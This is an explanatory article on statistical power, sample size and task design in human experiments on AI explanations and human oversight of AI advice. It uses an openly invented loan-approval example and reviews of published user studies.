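# Statistical power and proxy tasks in human studies of AI explanation and oversight

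## What do human studies of explanation and oversight measure?

Many AI systems advise a person, who then makes the decision. A loan officer may accept or overrule a system's recommendation to refuse a loan, and a doctor may do the same when a system flags a scan. Researchers run experiments on people to find out how well this arrangement works. Much of that research concerns explanations, which accompany an AI output to show why the system produced it. They can be highlighted features of the case, similar past cases, or written reasons. The rest concerns oversight, in which a person checks the output in order to accept, correct or reject it. The two subjects are linked because the usual argument for explanations is that they make checking possible. The hope, as Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) put it in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, is that if a system can explain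 its reasoning, people can verify whether that reasoning is sound.

### One experiment, three comparisons

Suppose, in an invented example with invented figures, that a bank wants to know whether to add explanations to its loan-advice system. A researcher selects 20 past loans, some repaid and some not, so that every application has a right answer. The AI gives that answer on 16 of the 20, an accuracy of 80%. The researcher randomly assigns 300 people to three groups of 100, so that only chance and the help they receive can make the groups differ. Everyone judges the same 20 applications. People in the unaided condition get no AI help, those in the advice-only condition see the AI's recommendation, and those in the explanation condition see the recommendation and a list of the features that weighed most in it.

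| | Accuracy | Accepted the advice when it was right (16 items) | Accepted the advice when it was wrong (4 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 65% | – | – |
| Advice only | 73% | 80% | 55% |
| Advice and explanation | 73% | 85% | 75% |
| AI alone | 80% | – | – |

People given the AI's advice with explanations were 8 percentage points more accurate than people working unaided. They were no more accurate than people given only the advice, so the whole gain came from the advice. They were 7 points less accurate than the AI alone, which did better than unaided people. All three comparisons are correct, and each bears on a separate choice. The first is a reason to introduce the system with its explanations if the alternative is no system at all. The second is a reason not to spend money on the explanations. The third raises the awkward possibility that the bank would make more accurate decisions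 by leaving the person out.

Published research shows much the same pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others), uses the standard terms "augmentation" for when a person with AI beats the person alone, and "synergy" for when the pair beats both the person alone and the AI alone. Its successor, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), found augmentation on average, but the pair did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. Only 171 of its effect sizes came with a measurement of the AI working alone, compared with 1,955 for augmentation, so most of this literature can't be used to tell whether the pair beat the AI. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the explanation. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) isolated that effect by pooling studies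 with an unaided group separately from those with an advice-only group. Explained advice was associated with better performance than no help, but the further gain over advice alone was small.

*Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reports a real experiment similar to the invented one. After eight practice applications, 288 people each accepted or rejected eight loan applications. Some had no AI, some saw the AI's advice with its confidence and accuracy, and the rest also saw one of four styles of explanation: similar applicants, feature weights, if-then rules, or counterfactuals, which show what change in the application would have changed the AI's answer.

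### The outcomes

Accuracy, the share of right decisions, is the outcome most people have in mind, but it can hide differences in how people respond to the AI's advice. Both assisted groups in the table score 73%. However, explanations raised over-reliance, which is accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong, from 55% to 75%, and cut the wrongful rejection of correct advice from 20% to 15%. The AI was right on 16 items and wrong on four, so the small improvement on the 16 cancelled the large deterioration on the four.

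The cancellation depends on which items the researcher chose. Cau and Spano told participants that their AI was 83% accurate, but deliberately picked applications on which it was right only five times out of eight, to see whether people would follow bad advice. With that mix, the behaviour in the table would give 67% accuracy for advice only and 62.5% for explanations, an apparent harm. With an AI that is right on 95% of items, the figures would be 78% and 82%, an apparent benefit. When a study reports only accuracy, its result therefore partly reflects the choice of items.

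For this reason, many researchers split the result by whether the AI was right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the rate at which participants followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily produce. The paper warns against reading these results as evidence that explanations help people tell good advice from bad.

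Studies also record time, because explanations take time to read, and the bank loses out if they double the time per application without changing accuracy. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, sorted the measures in 97 papers with user studies into four groups: trust, understanding, usability (such as workload and satisfaction) and the performance of person and AI together. Researchers measure trust by questionnaire or by how often people agree with the AI. Agreement is a poor guide to good decisions. In the invented data, it rises from 75% to 83% with explanations while accuracy stays the same. Researchers measure understanding by asking people how well they understand the system or by testing them. Rong and colleagues found that explanations had positive effects on reported understanding but mixed effects on tested understanding.

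People can perform worse with the explanations they prefer. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, gave people AI advice about the fat content of meals. Participants preferred and trusted explanations that listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, but they caught more of its errors when the explanations showed pictures of similar meals.

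### Effect size, intervals and power

Whether 8 points is a large gain depends partly on how much people's scores differ anyway. The standard deviation measures that spread and is roughly the typical distance between one person's score and the group's average. Suppose it is 16 points in the loan experiment. Dividing the difference between two groups by the standard deviation gives the effect size, written d or g. Here it is 0.5, which is medium by a common convention. Researchers can use effect sizes to compare experiments that used different scales, but the bank could not tell from an effect size alone how many loans it would get right.

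Another 300 recruits would produce slightly different averages. A 95% confidence interval allows for this by giving a range, calculated by a method that would capture the true difference in 95 out of 100 repetitions of the study. The interval for the 8-point gain over the unaided group runs from about 3.6 to 12.4 points. The interval for explanation compared with advice only runs from about 4.4 points of harm to 4.4 points of benefit.

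A result is statistically significant when a difference at least that large would seldom arise if the true difference were zero. The probability of such a difference is the p-value, and "seldom" usually means below 5%, or equivalently that the 95% interval excludes zero. The gain over the unaided group is significant, but the difference between the explanation and advice-only groups is a null result because it is not significant. That does not establish that explanations have no effect. The data are consistent with a true benefit of four percentage points, which would mean 400 more correct decisions a year at a bank with 10,000 annual applications.

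Testing several hypotheses at once raises the chance that one will pass by luck, so careful researchers use a stricter threshold. Cau and Spano set theirs at 1% for their main tests. They had predicted that feature weights would improve accuracy, but the p-value was 3.5%, below the usual 5% threshold but above their own. Their pairwise tests found no significant difference in accuracy between any two conditions. In the abstract, they nevertheless report that counterfactual explanations improved accuracy. That finding rests on analyses outside the planned test, so it deserves less weight.

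Statistical power is the probability that a study finds a significant result when an effect of a stated size exists. With 100 people per group, the loan experiment has about 94% power to detect an effect of 0.5. With 25 per group, it has about 41%, so it would miss an effect of that size more often than detect it. Smaller effects are harder to detect. If explanations added 3 points over advice alone, a study with 100 people per group would detect the gain only about a quarter of the time. The comparison that isolates the explanation therefore usually needs the largest study.

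### Real tasks, simplified tasks and tests without people

The loan experiment uses a decision task, in which participants make the decision that the AI is there to support. Many studies use a different task. Buçinca and colleagues ran both kinds with the same 24 pictures of meals. In one experiment, participants decided whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients on the plate, with no AI, with advice only, or with advice and an explanation. In the other, they learned the true fat content, saw the explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. Predicting the AI's output from the input and an explanation is called forward simulation. It requires people to attend to the explanation, which they may ignore when making an actual decision.

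Doshi-Velez and Kim had proposed a division of such evaluations in 2017 that researchers still use.

- Application-grounded evaluation puts real users on the real task, or on a shortened version of it: doctors making diagnoses, for instance. It is the most expensive kind and gives the most direct evidence.
- Human-grounded evaluation gives people, often lay people, a simplified task that keeps the essence of the application. Forward simulation belongs here, and so does choosing the better of two explanations. Participants are cheaper and easier to find.
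- Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher scores an explanation or a model on some formal property, such as how few features it uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this most appropriate once experiments with people had shown that the property matters.

Doshi-Velez and Kim used "proxy tasks" for tests without people. Buçinca and colleagues use it for an artificial task that people perform in place of the real decision, which is now the more helpful sense. A separate empirical literature examines whether results on proxy tasks predict results on real decisions.

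Studies do not always fit a single category. Cau and Spano set a decision task that was a simplified version of real loan approval, but their participants came from Prolific, an online recruitment platform, and were not the people who make these decisions. They rated their experience of loan approval at 1.83 on a scale from 1 to 5.

### When the person cannot check the answer

Anyone can read a loan application and form some opinion of it. In the meal experiment, a participant could see from the plate that the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. In much oversight, the reviewer cannot judge the material so directly, because it may be thousands of lines of AI-written code, a summary of documents too long to read, or a proof beyond the reviewer's training.

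People's unaided accuracy may be close to guessing, so improving on it is a low bar. Researchers need an answer key, either from experts with more time or from errors they plant in the material. The natural outcomes to measure are the share of errors that people catch and the share of sound work that they wrongly reject. The assistance may also go beyond an explanation. For example, a second AI system might criticise the first one's answer, and that criticism can also be mistaken.

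The law already relies on this kind of checking. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret the output, override it, and remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page lists credit scoring for loans as a high-risk use. These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed their start to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU safety legislation. Late technical standards were one reason for the postponement, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline. Article 14 and company policies that require human review of AI output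 both rest on the assumption that the reviewer will notice when the system is wrong.

### Four ways to be misled

A study of that assumption can have too few people or too few items. The AI in Cau and Spano's experiment gave wrong advice on three of the eight main loan applications, so the experiment's evidence about over-reliance comes from only those three, however many people judged them.

A human study of AI explanation or oversight can test people on the wrong task. People who predict an AI's answers well have shown that they can follow its explanations when told to, but they may still miss its mistakes when deciding about a loan.

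A study's comparison groups may not support its conclusion. An experiment that compares only unaided people with people who see both the AI's advice and an explanation cannot separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice. It also needs the AI's own score to show whether people improved on the AI's performance.

The setting can also be unrealistic. Cau and Spano's participants spent 18 minutes on average and earned an extra 12 pence for each correct decision in the main session. A loan officer, by contrast, reads applications all day, answers to a manager, and may wait years to learn which borrowers defaulted.

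## How many participants and items does a study need?

A study needs enough people and items to detect the smallest effect that would matter for the decision it is meant to inform. For the bank in the invented loan experiment, this smallest effect of interest might be the gain in accuracy that would just cover the cost of building the explanations. Once researchers have chosen this effect, a short calculation gives the number of people needed to compare two groups.

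### The formula for two groups

Suppose each group has n people, whose scores have a standard deviation of σ. A group's average has a standard error of σ/√n, which is the typical distance between that average and the one an unlimited number of people would give. The difference between two such averages has a larger standard error, σ√(2/n). The effect size d is this difference divided by σ, so an estimate of d has a standard error of √(2/n).

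At the 5% level, a difference is significant when the estimate lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly that large, half of all studies would fall short of the threshold and power would be 50%. For 80% power, the true effect has to lie a further 0.84 standard errors out, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. The true effect must therefore equal 2.8 standard errors:

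d = 2.8 × √(2/n), and so n = 2 × 2.8² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Detecting an effect of 0.5 standard deviations with 80% power requires 63 people per group. An effect of 0.2 requires about 390, and an effect of 0.09, Haag's pooled estimate for adding explanations to AI advice, requires about 1,940. Halving the effect quadruples the required sample. In the loan experiment, the standard deviation was 16 percentage points, so 100 people per group give 80% power only for differences of about 6.3 points or more. An effect of 0.09 would be a difference of 1.4 points.

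Exact calculations give slightly larger numbers, because researchers must estimate the standard deviation from the same data. Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues (2022) calculate in *Have I Got the Power?* that a study needs 64 participants per group for an effect of 0.5, and that 30 per group gives a power of roughly 0.475.

The constant 15.7 depends on the chosen error rates, and rises to 21 for 90% power. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets a significance threshold of 0.005 for novel causal claims, which raises the constant to about 26.6 at 80% power. Detecting an effect of 0.09 would then require nearly 3,300 people per group.

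### Many answers from one person

Counting answers instead of people overstates how much information a study has. If 40 people judge 25 items each, the study has 1,000 answers, but these give less information than 1,000 answers from separate people. The reason is clustering: some people are better at the task than others, or readier to accept advice, so one person's answers resemble each other.

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, measures the likeness as the share of the variance in answers that lies between people. Call the variance of a single answer V. The average of m answers from one person then has a variance of V × [ICC + (1 − ICC)/m]. Asking more questions shrinks only the second term. The average of m independent answers would have a variance of V/m, and the ratio between the two is the design effect:

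design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

If 40 people give 25 answers each and the ICC is 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the 1,000 answers are equivalent to about 294 independent ones. Asking each person another 25 questions would raise that to only 339, whereas recruiting another 40 people would raise it to 588. Answers from 40 people with this ICC are never equivalent to more than 400 independent ones, however many questions each person answers.

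Ignoring the clustering increases false positives. If each person works in only one condition, an analysis that treats the 1,000 answers as independent understates the standard error by a factor of 1.8. A test with a nominal false positive rate of 5% would then have an actual rate of about 29%.

Researchers can avoid this by analysing one average score per person. The 15.7/d² formula applies directly to these averages because their standard deviation already reflects the clustering. The number of items still matters because averages over more items vary less between people. At 73% accuracy and an ICC of 0.1, the standard deviation is about 17 points with 20 items per person and 23 points with five. The same gain in percentage points is therefore a larger d, and easier to detect, when each person judges more items.

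Participants do not always differ much in accuracy. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 participants with AI advice each judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable. In the fitted model, the variance between participants was practically zero. Their scores had a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points, about what chance alone produces in 16 answers at 64% accuracy. The cars differed far more in difficulty. The model's estimated accuracy was 64% for an average listing, roughly 41% for one a standard deviation harder, and 82% for one a standard deviation easier.

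### Items are a sample too

Researchers usually treat their participants as a sample from a wider population, but they don't treat their items that way. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, argue that they should whenever the conclusion is meant to hold for other items. For example, a claim that explanations help people judge loan applications is about applications in general, so the 20 applications used in a study should be treated as a sample too.

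Items can be treated as a random sample even though researchers seldom draw them, or participants, at random. According to *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019), it is enough that the researcher could have chosen other items. The paper gives the hypothetical example of laboratories that record whether each picture's file size is an odd or even number of bytes. In a small set of pictures, the odd ones will happen to be somewhat easier or harder than the even ones. With enough participants, this meaningless difference becomes statistically significant, and a second laboratory using the same pictures would find it again. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* therefore recommends that replications use new items, and often more of them.

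For research on explanations, the variation in the explanation's effect from item to item matters most. A list of features may expose the AI's mistake on one application and make its mistake on another look convincing. If the effect averaged a gain of 3 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.15 (15 points) across items, it would lie between a loss of 12 points and a gain of 18 on about two-thirds of applications.

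A study with 24 items samples only 24 of these effects. Their average typically differs from the average over all possible items by 0.15/√24, or 3.1 points. Multiplying by 2.8, as before, gives a smallest detectable effect of about 8.6 points. Adding participants can't lower this figure, because it only makes the estimated effect on those 24 items more precise.

The full formula applies when each person works in one condition and every item appears in both:

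variance of the difference = τ²/q + 2σₚ²/n + 2σₑ²/(nq)

Here q is the number of items, n is the number of people per group, and τ is the standard deviation of the explanation's effect across items. σₚ² is the variance between people, and σₑ² is the variance left in single answers. The formula restates one from Judd and colleagues, who code the two conditions as +1 and −1, so their variance for the item effects is a quarter of τ². Item difficulty cancels out because both groups get the same items. The first term is the only one without n, so it sets a floor that adding people cannot lower.

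Drawing each person's items from a larger pool lowers the floor on detectable effects without requiring anyone to judge more items. The following figures are the smallest effects, in percentage points, detectable with 80% power when each person judges 24 items. They assume τ = 0.15, accuracy near 70% and an ICC of 0.1.

| People per group | Same 24 items for everyone | 24 from a pool of 96 | 24 from a pool of 240 |
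|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12.8 | 10.4 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 8.0 | 7.3 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| No limit | 8.6 | 4.3 | 2.7 |

With 24 shared items, increasing each group from 100 to 500 people gains less than two points. Spreading 100 people per group over a pool of 96 items gains nearly three points, and the only extra work is preparing the items. That work can be substantial, since every loan needs a known outcome and every scan needs a confirmed diagnosis. For such cases, Judd and colleagues suggest a compromise in which blocks of people share items. If 30 people give 15 answers each, a separate set for everyone would take 450 items, but three blocks of ten people, with one set of 15 items per block, would take only 45.

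The floor depends on the assumption that the effect varies by 0.15 across items. If it varied by only 0.05, the floor with 24 items would be 2.9 points. With so few items, the normal approximation slightly understates the floor, and correcting for this raises it from 8.6 to close to 9 points. There is no floor if the researcher draws conclusions only about the items used, but few readers are interested in only those items.

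Having too few items weakens evidence on over-reliance most, because over-reliance can be measured only on items where the AI's advice is wrong, and studies include few of these. Cau and Spano's experiment had three. If the effect of explanations varied across such items with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the experiment could not reliably detect an average effect smaller than 24 points.

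### Claims that an effect depends on whether the AI is right

Many of the interesting claims about explanations are conditional, such as "explanations help only when the AI is wrong". This claim compares the effect of explanations on items where the AI is wrong with their effect on items where it is right. Statisticians call the difference between the two effects an interaction and their average a main effect.

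Testing two effects separately does not test whether they differ. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the rise in acceptance with explanations was significant for correct advice but not for wrong advice. A direct test found no significant difference between the two rises (p = .387), so the data do not support the conclusion that explanations affect people only when the advice is right.

Interactions need large samples. The blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) considers an experiment in which N people are split evenly between two treatments and between two types of people. The main effect compares two halves of the sample and has a standard error of 2σ/√N. The interaction combines the averages of four quarters, each noisier than a half, so its standard error is twice as large, at 4σ/√N. If the interaction is also half the size of the main effect, its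 signal-to-noise ratio is a quarter of the main effect's. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, matching the main effect's ratio takes 4² = 16 times as many people. A study with 80% power for the main effect has only 10% power for such an interaction.

The factor of 16 rests on the assumption about size. Applied to an invented effect of explanations on accuracy, in percentage points, the same reasoning gives:

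| Effect when the AI is wrong | Effect when the AI is right | Main effect | Interaction | Sample needed, relative to the main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +30 | −10 | 10 | 40 | a quarter |
| +40 | 0 | 20 | 40 | the same |
| +30 | +10 | 20 | 20 | 4 times |
| +25 | +15 | 20 | 10 | 16 times |

An effect that occurs only when the AI is wrong is easier to detect than one that is somewhat larger when the AI is wrong. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* sorts interactions in a similar way, by whether the second effect is reversed, absent or weaker. In a table in *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials*, the total sample rises from 664 to 10,624 as the interaction shrinks from twice the main effect to half of it. Researchers do not know the pattern in advance, so planning for a reversal is optimistic.

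The rule also assumes that each person belongs to only one of the four groups. Studies of AI advice usually show everyone both right and wrong advice, so researchers can compare each person's answers on the two kinds of item, which cancels out differences in general ability. On the variances assumed earlier, with 16 right and four wrong items, an interaction half the size of the main effect then needs about eight times the sample instead of 16 times. But having only four wrong items again limits how small an interaction the study can detect. If the effect of explanations varies across items with a standard deviation of 0.15, no number of participants would give 80% power for an interaction smaller than about 23 points.

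A researcher who wants to show that explanations help people tell good advice from bad has to test the interaction between explanations and AI correctness on acceptance, as *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* did, rather than on accuracy. Suppose explanations raise acceptance of all advice by 5 percentage points, whether it is right or wrong. Accuracy then rises by 5 points on the items the AI gets right and falls by 5 on the rest. That is an interaction of 10 points, although people have become no better at judging the advice.

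*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) illustrates these problems. It tested an AI that detects concepts in an email, such as time pressure, and uses them to judge whether the email is fraudulent. The 363 participants each judged ten emails, two of which the AI misclassified. On the misclassified emails, accuracy was 55% among participants shown only the AI's verdict and 68% among those who also saw the concepts (p = .047). The interaction between type of support and AI correctness was significant (p = .002), but that test included people with no AI, whom wrong advice cannot mislead, so it does not show that the benefit of seeing the concepts differs between right and wrong verdicts. The pool also contained only six misclassified emails. If the benefit varied between emails with a standard deviation of 15 points, the choice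 of those six would by itself give the 13-point gain a standard error of about 6 points.

### Using each person in both conditions

In a within-participant design, each person works in both conditions, for example judging ten loan applications with explanations and ten without. Comparing each person's two scores removes stable differences in ability between people. If r is the correlation between people's scores in the two conditions, the total number of people needed is 15.7 × (1 − r)/d², compared with 31.4/d² for two separate groups. Ten items per condition and an ICC of 0.1 would produce a correlation of roughly 0.5. With that correlation, an effect of d = 0.5 needs 32 people in total instead of 126.

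Part of that saving comes from each person doing twice the work. If each person judges 20 applications whichever design is used, the within-participant design still needs only about a third as many people. It does not lower the floor, because the number of items and the variation between them stay the same.

When the same participants work both with and without explanations, one condition can affect how they behave in the other. Someone who has read ten explanations may have learned that the AI gives too much weight to income, and will remember this when the explanations disappear. A participant who sees both conditions may also guess what the study is about. Researchers respond by counterbalancing, so that half the participants start with explanations and half without. Each item also appears with an explanation for some people and without one for others, so that nobody judges the same item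 twice.

Counterbalancing evens out fatigue and practice, which affect both orders alike, but not learning that carries over from only one condition to the other. If explanations teach people something that lasts, those who saw them first will also do better in the advice-only half, and the measured benefit will be too small. Researchers can check for this by testing whether the effect depends on order, but that is a test of an interaction and has the same low power. Discarding everyone's second half solves the problem, but the study then loses the advantage of needing fewer participants. The within-participant design therefore suits questions about a passing effect, such as whether highlighting helps on the current item, better than questions about what people learn from explanations. Bogani and colleagues kept their conditions separate and also did not tell participants whether their answers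 were correct, partly to limit learning from one item to the next.

### Power by simulation

Researchers can estimate a study's power by simulating its data many times and counting how often the planned analysis detects the simulated effect. This is useful for a study with yes-or-no answers, unequal numbers of right and wrong items, a random draw of items for each person and an interaction, because no short formula covers that combination. The analysis is usually a mixed model, a regression that estimates average effects and how much they vary between people and between items.

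1. Write down the model that will analyse the real data. For a two-group study it might be `correct ~ explanation + (1 | person) + (explanation | item)`. In this notation each person has their own general level of accuracy, and each item has its own difficulty and its own response to the explanation.
2. Give every part a value. The effect of the explanation should be the smallest effect of interest. The spreads can come from earlier studies with similar tasks.
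3. Draw imaginary people and items with those spreads, calculate each person's probability of answering each item correctly, and decide each answer by a weighted coin toss.
4. Fit the model to the invented answers and note whether the effect is significant.
5. Repeat the drawing and fitting, say, 1,000 times. The share of significant results is the estimated power, accurate to within about 2.5 percentage points if the true figure is 80%.
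6. Change the numbers of people and items until the power is high enough, then try less favourable values for the spreads.

MRC CBU's *Is it really difficult to detect interactions?* describes the core of the method as generating random data, fitting a model and counting the significant results. A useful extra check is to set the effect to zero and see whether about 5% of the simulated studies still come out significant, as they should. A much higher share means that the planned analysis ignores some source of variation.

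It is easy to leave out the model term that lets an explanation's effect vary from item to item. Both *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* and Bogani and colleagues used models in which items differed only in difficulty. Their p-values therefore don't account for the possibility that explanations might work differently on other cars or other emails. A simulation built on the same model would ignore the limit that the number of items places on power, and so would overestimate power.

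*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) is a typical example of using simulation to estimate power. The researchers fitted a mixed model to data from a 57-person pilot, predicting whether a person would switch to the AI's view from the confidence and detail of its answer, among other things. They then used the effects and variability from the pilot to simulate studies with 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 participants. Power passed 80% at 300. They recruited 320 people and kept 304.

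### Why small pilots mislead

A simulation's accuracy depends on the effect size assumed, and a small pilot estimates that imprecisely. With 15 people per group, an estimate of d has a standard error of 0.37. If the true effect is 0.2, pilot estimates will commonly fall anywhere from −0.5 to 0.9. A researcher who observed 0.9 would plan for about 20 people per group, when the true effect calls for about 390. One who observed a negative effect might drop the idea. Studies are therefore disproportionately likely to go ahead when their pilots overestimated the effect.

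Picking out the strongest results from a pilot makes this worse. *Can't Stop* (2026), a study of ways to interrupt endless scrolling on short-video apps, planned its sample size from its first 30 participants. The researchers estimated how the effects of visual and haptic interruptions varied with traits and states such as impulsivity, sleepiness and stress. To save computing time, they simulated only the factors whose estimates were more than two standard errors from zero, and concluded that 90 participants would give 80% power. If a dozen such interactions were independent and all truly zero, there would still be a 46% chance that at least one passed such a filter. If an effect's true size were one standard error in the pilot, an estimate that passed would be about two and a half times too large, and the planned sample would be about six times too small.

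Even a larger study may not estimate an effect precisely enough to set the sample size for the next one. *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* works through a published example with 52 and 74 people in its two groups and an estimated effect of 0.43 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.80). By the 15.7/d² formula, the next study would need 25 people per group if the true effect is 0.80 and about 3,200 if it is 0.07.

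A pilot is better used to check that people understand the task and to estimate roughly how much the results vary. Researchers should base the effect size they plan for on the decision at stake, but many use a conventional value instead. Cau and Spano planned their loan study around a "medium" effect, which they gave as d = 0.25, and calculated that they needed 286 people. That calculation was for an overall test of whether their six conditions differed, and a comparison of any two conditions uses only a fraction of the sample.

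### Auditing a finished study

The statisticians Hoenig and Heisey argued in 2001 that calculating a completed study's power from the effect it observed only restates the p-value. This "observed power" is the chance of detecting an effect of the size the study found. It is always about 50% when p is exactly .05, and lower when the result is non-significant, so it cannot show whether a null result came from too little power or from the absence of an effect.

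The argument revived in 2026. *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* accepts the objection for a single study with a borderline result. In the example with an effect of 0.43, the estimated power is 65%, but the interval for the effect is compatible with power anywhere from 6% to 99%. The essay adds that a power calculation for a new study is just as uncertain if it uses the same estimate. It defends the calculation for sets of studies. If five studies each had a 30% chance of a significant result, all five would be significant only about twice in a thousand times, so five significant results would suggest that someone left out the nonsignificant ones.

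For a single study, an auditor can avoid the dispute by calculating the smallest effect the design could have detected, which doesn't require the observed effect. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports this as 3.7 points for comparing everyone who saw explanations with everyone who did not, and 5.9 points for comparing two single conditions. The 3.7 matches a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in only one direction; for a two-sided test, it would be about 4.2. The observed gain from explanations was 2.9 points, which was significant on the one-sided test but smaller than the study could reliably detect. In Cau and Spano's experiment, an even split of the 288 participants would put 48 in each condition. Two groups of that size have 80% power at the 5% level only for effects of about 0.57 or more, over six times the pooled estimate for explanations. Accounting for the experiment's use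 of only eight loan applications would raise that threshold further.

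## How large and how carefully run are the published studies?

Most papers on explainable AI, the field that develops explanations, report no test on people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large database of papers and preprints and found 18,254 on explainable or interpretable AI. Of these, 253 also had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract. The researchers read those 253 and concluded that 128 had tested a method on people, or 0.7% of the 18,254.

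The true share must be higher, because the search terms left out "user study", a common name for such experiments, and the search missed any paper whose title and abstract do not mention its experiment. A review discussed below covers 607 papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. They cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five had tested on users. Their more telling finding is that 109 (46%) of the 237 relevant papers that did use such a phrase had no human evaluation. Some authors had only compared their method's output with data that people had labelled earlier. Others argued that their method was explainable by design and so needed no test.

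### Reasons for the sample size

Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 user studies published between January 2012 and July 2022 and found that 194 (88.2%) gave no reason for their sample size. They accepted as a reason a power analysis, a rule of thumb, consistency with earlier studies, a practical limit such as money, or, for interviews, the point at which further participants stop adding new ideas. Of the 126 purely quantitative studies, 111 reported no power analysis.

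Advance power analyses are about as rare in usable security research as in explanation research. The Behavioural Security and Privacy Group (2025) found them in only 8 of 74 quantitative usable security papers from 2020 and 2021 (11%), compared with 12% in Peters and Carman's sample.

The 26 papers that gave a reason for their sample size tended to have larger samples, but the correlation was weak (0.18), so a missing reason does not prove that a sample was too small. A power analysis does not guarantee a large enough sample either. Cau and Spano reported one for their loan experiment, but the experiment still had too few people per condition to compare two kinds of explanation reliably. Consistency with earlier studies is also a doubtful reason, because those studies may have been too small themselves. For guidance, Peters and Carman refer researchers to sources that include a 2016 paper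 by Caine on "local standards" for sample size at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction.

### Conclusions about people in general

Peters and Carman also classified each paper by how broadly it generalized its results. They labelled a paper "restricted" if it limited its claims to its own participants or a specific population, for instance by referring to "our participants" or "U.S. users", or by reporting results in the past tense. They labelled it "unrestricted" if the abstract, results, discussion or conclusion contained at least one claim about users, people or humans in general, such as "People prefer item-centric but not user-centric or socio-centric explanations." Of the 220 papers, 150 (68.2%) were unrestricted, and 127 of those gave no reason for their sample size.

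A paper is coded as making a broad claim if it contains a single broad sentence, however many careful ones it also has, and even if it includes a full section on limitations. Peters and Carman defend this rule by arguing that authors revise a paper many times, so a broad claim that survives is probably one they believe. That is less convincing for abstracts, where space is short, and they concede that condensed formats encourage overgeneralisation. Many readers also take "people prefer" as a loose summary that allows exceptions. The suggested correction, "Participants preferred", changes the label without changing the evidence. Two outside raters who coded a quarter of the papers agreed with the original labels substantially but not perfectly (0.66 and 0.74, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). The 68.2% is best read as a measure of how researchers write, not of how many findings would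 fail with other people.

Peters and Carman also found no significant correlation between the breadth of a paper's claims and its sample size, but their data don't rule out a modest one. Among the quantitative studies, the correlation was 0.17, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.34. When they removed 14 preprints from the full set of papers, the correlation rose to 0.21 and became significant (p = .027). Sample size is in any case a poor test of whether a broad claim is justified, because a thousand online volunteers give a more precise average than a hundred but are no better a guide to how radiologists behave.

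Who took part matters at least as much as how many. Of the 220 studies, 152 tested only lay users, and in 107 of these there was no sign that the researchers had asked about technical background, which affects how people respond to explanations. Only 23 had clinicians, lawyers or other domain experts as their intended users. *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2024), a companion review of 206 studies, found that 99 did not report where their participants came from. Of the 107 that did, 87 had sampled only Western countries. Peters and Carman suspect that people elsewhere may want explanations that refer more to rules and social context, but none of the 206 studies had tested this, so it is unknown whether the Western samples make the findings wrong for other populations.

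Suh and colleagues found 128 papers with human tests, 13 of which did not report the number of participants. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey of the field, also describes unclear procedures and unspecified measures as common obstacles to repeating a study.

### What typical samples can detect

Slightly more than half of the user studies in the 97 papers that Rong and colleagues reviewed put each person in a single condition. Those studies usually have at least about 30 participants, and the largest had 1,070 people across three conditions and 1,250 across five. About 30% put every person in all conditions, and these generally had fewer participants. The smallest samples were of professionals, with fourteen medical professionals in one study and five radiologists in another.

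Applying the formula from the previous section to these numbers gives the smallest effect that each design has an 80% chance of detecting. The last column converts that effect into percentage points of accuracy, assuming the loan experiment's standard deviation of 16 points. The calculations assume groups of equal size, and the first two rows include a correction for small samples.

| Design | Smallest detectable effect (d) | In percentage points |
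|---|---|---|
| 10 people, each in both conditions | 1.0 | 16 |
| Two groups of 15 | 1.1 | 17 |
| Two of five groups, 250 people in each | 0.25 | 4 |
| Two of three groups, about 357 people in each | 0.21 | 3.4 |

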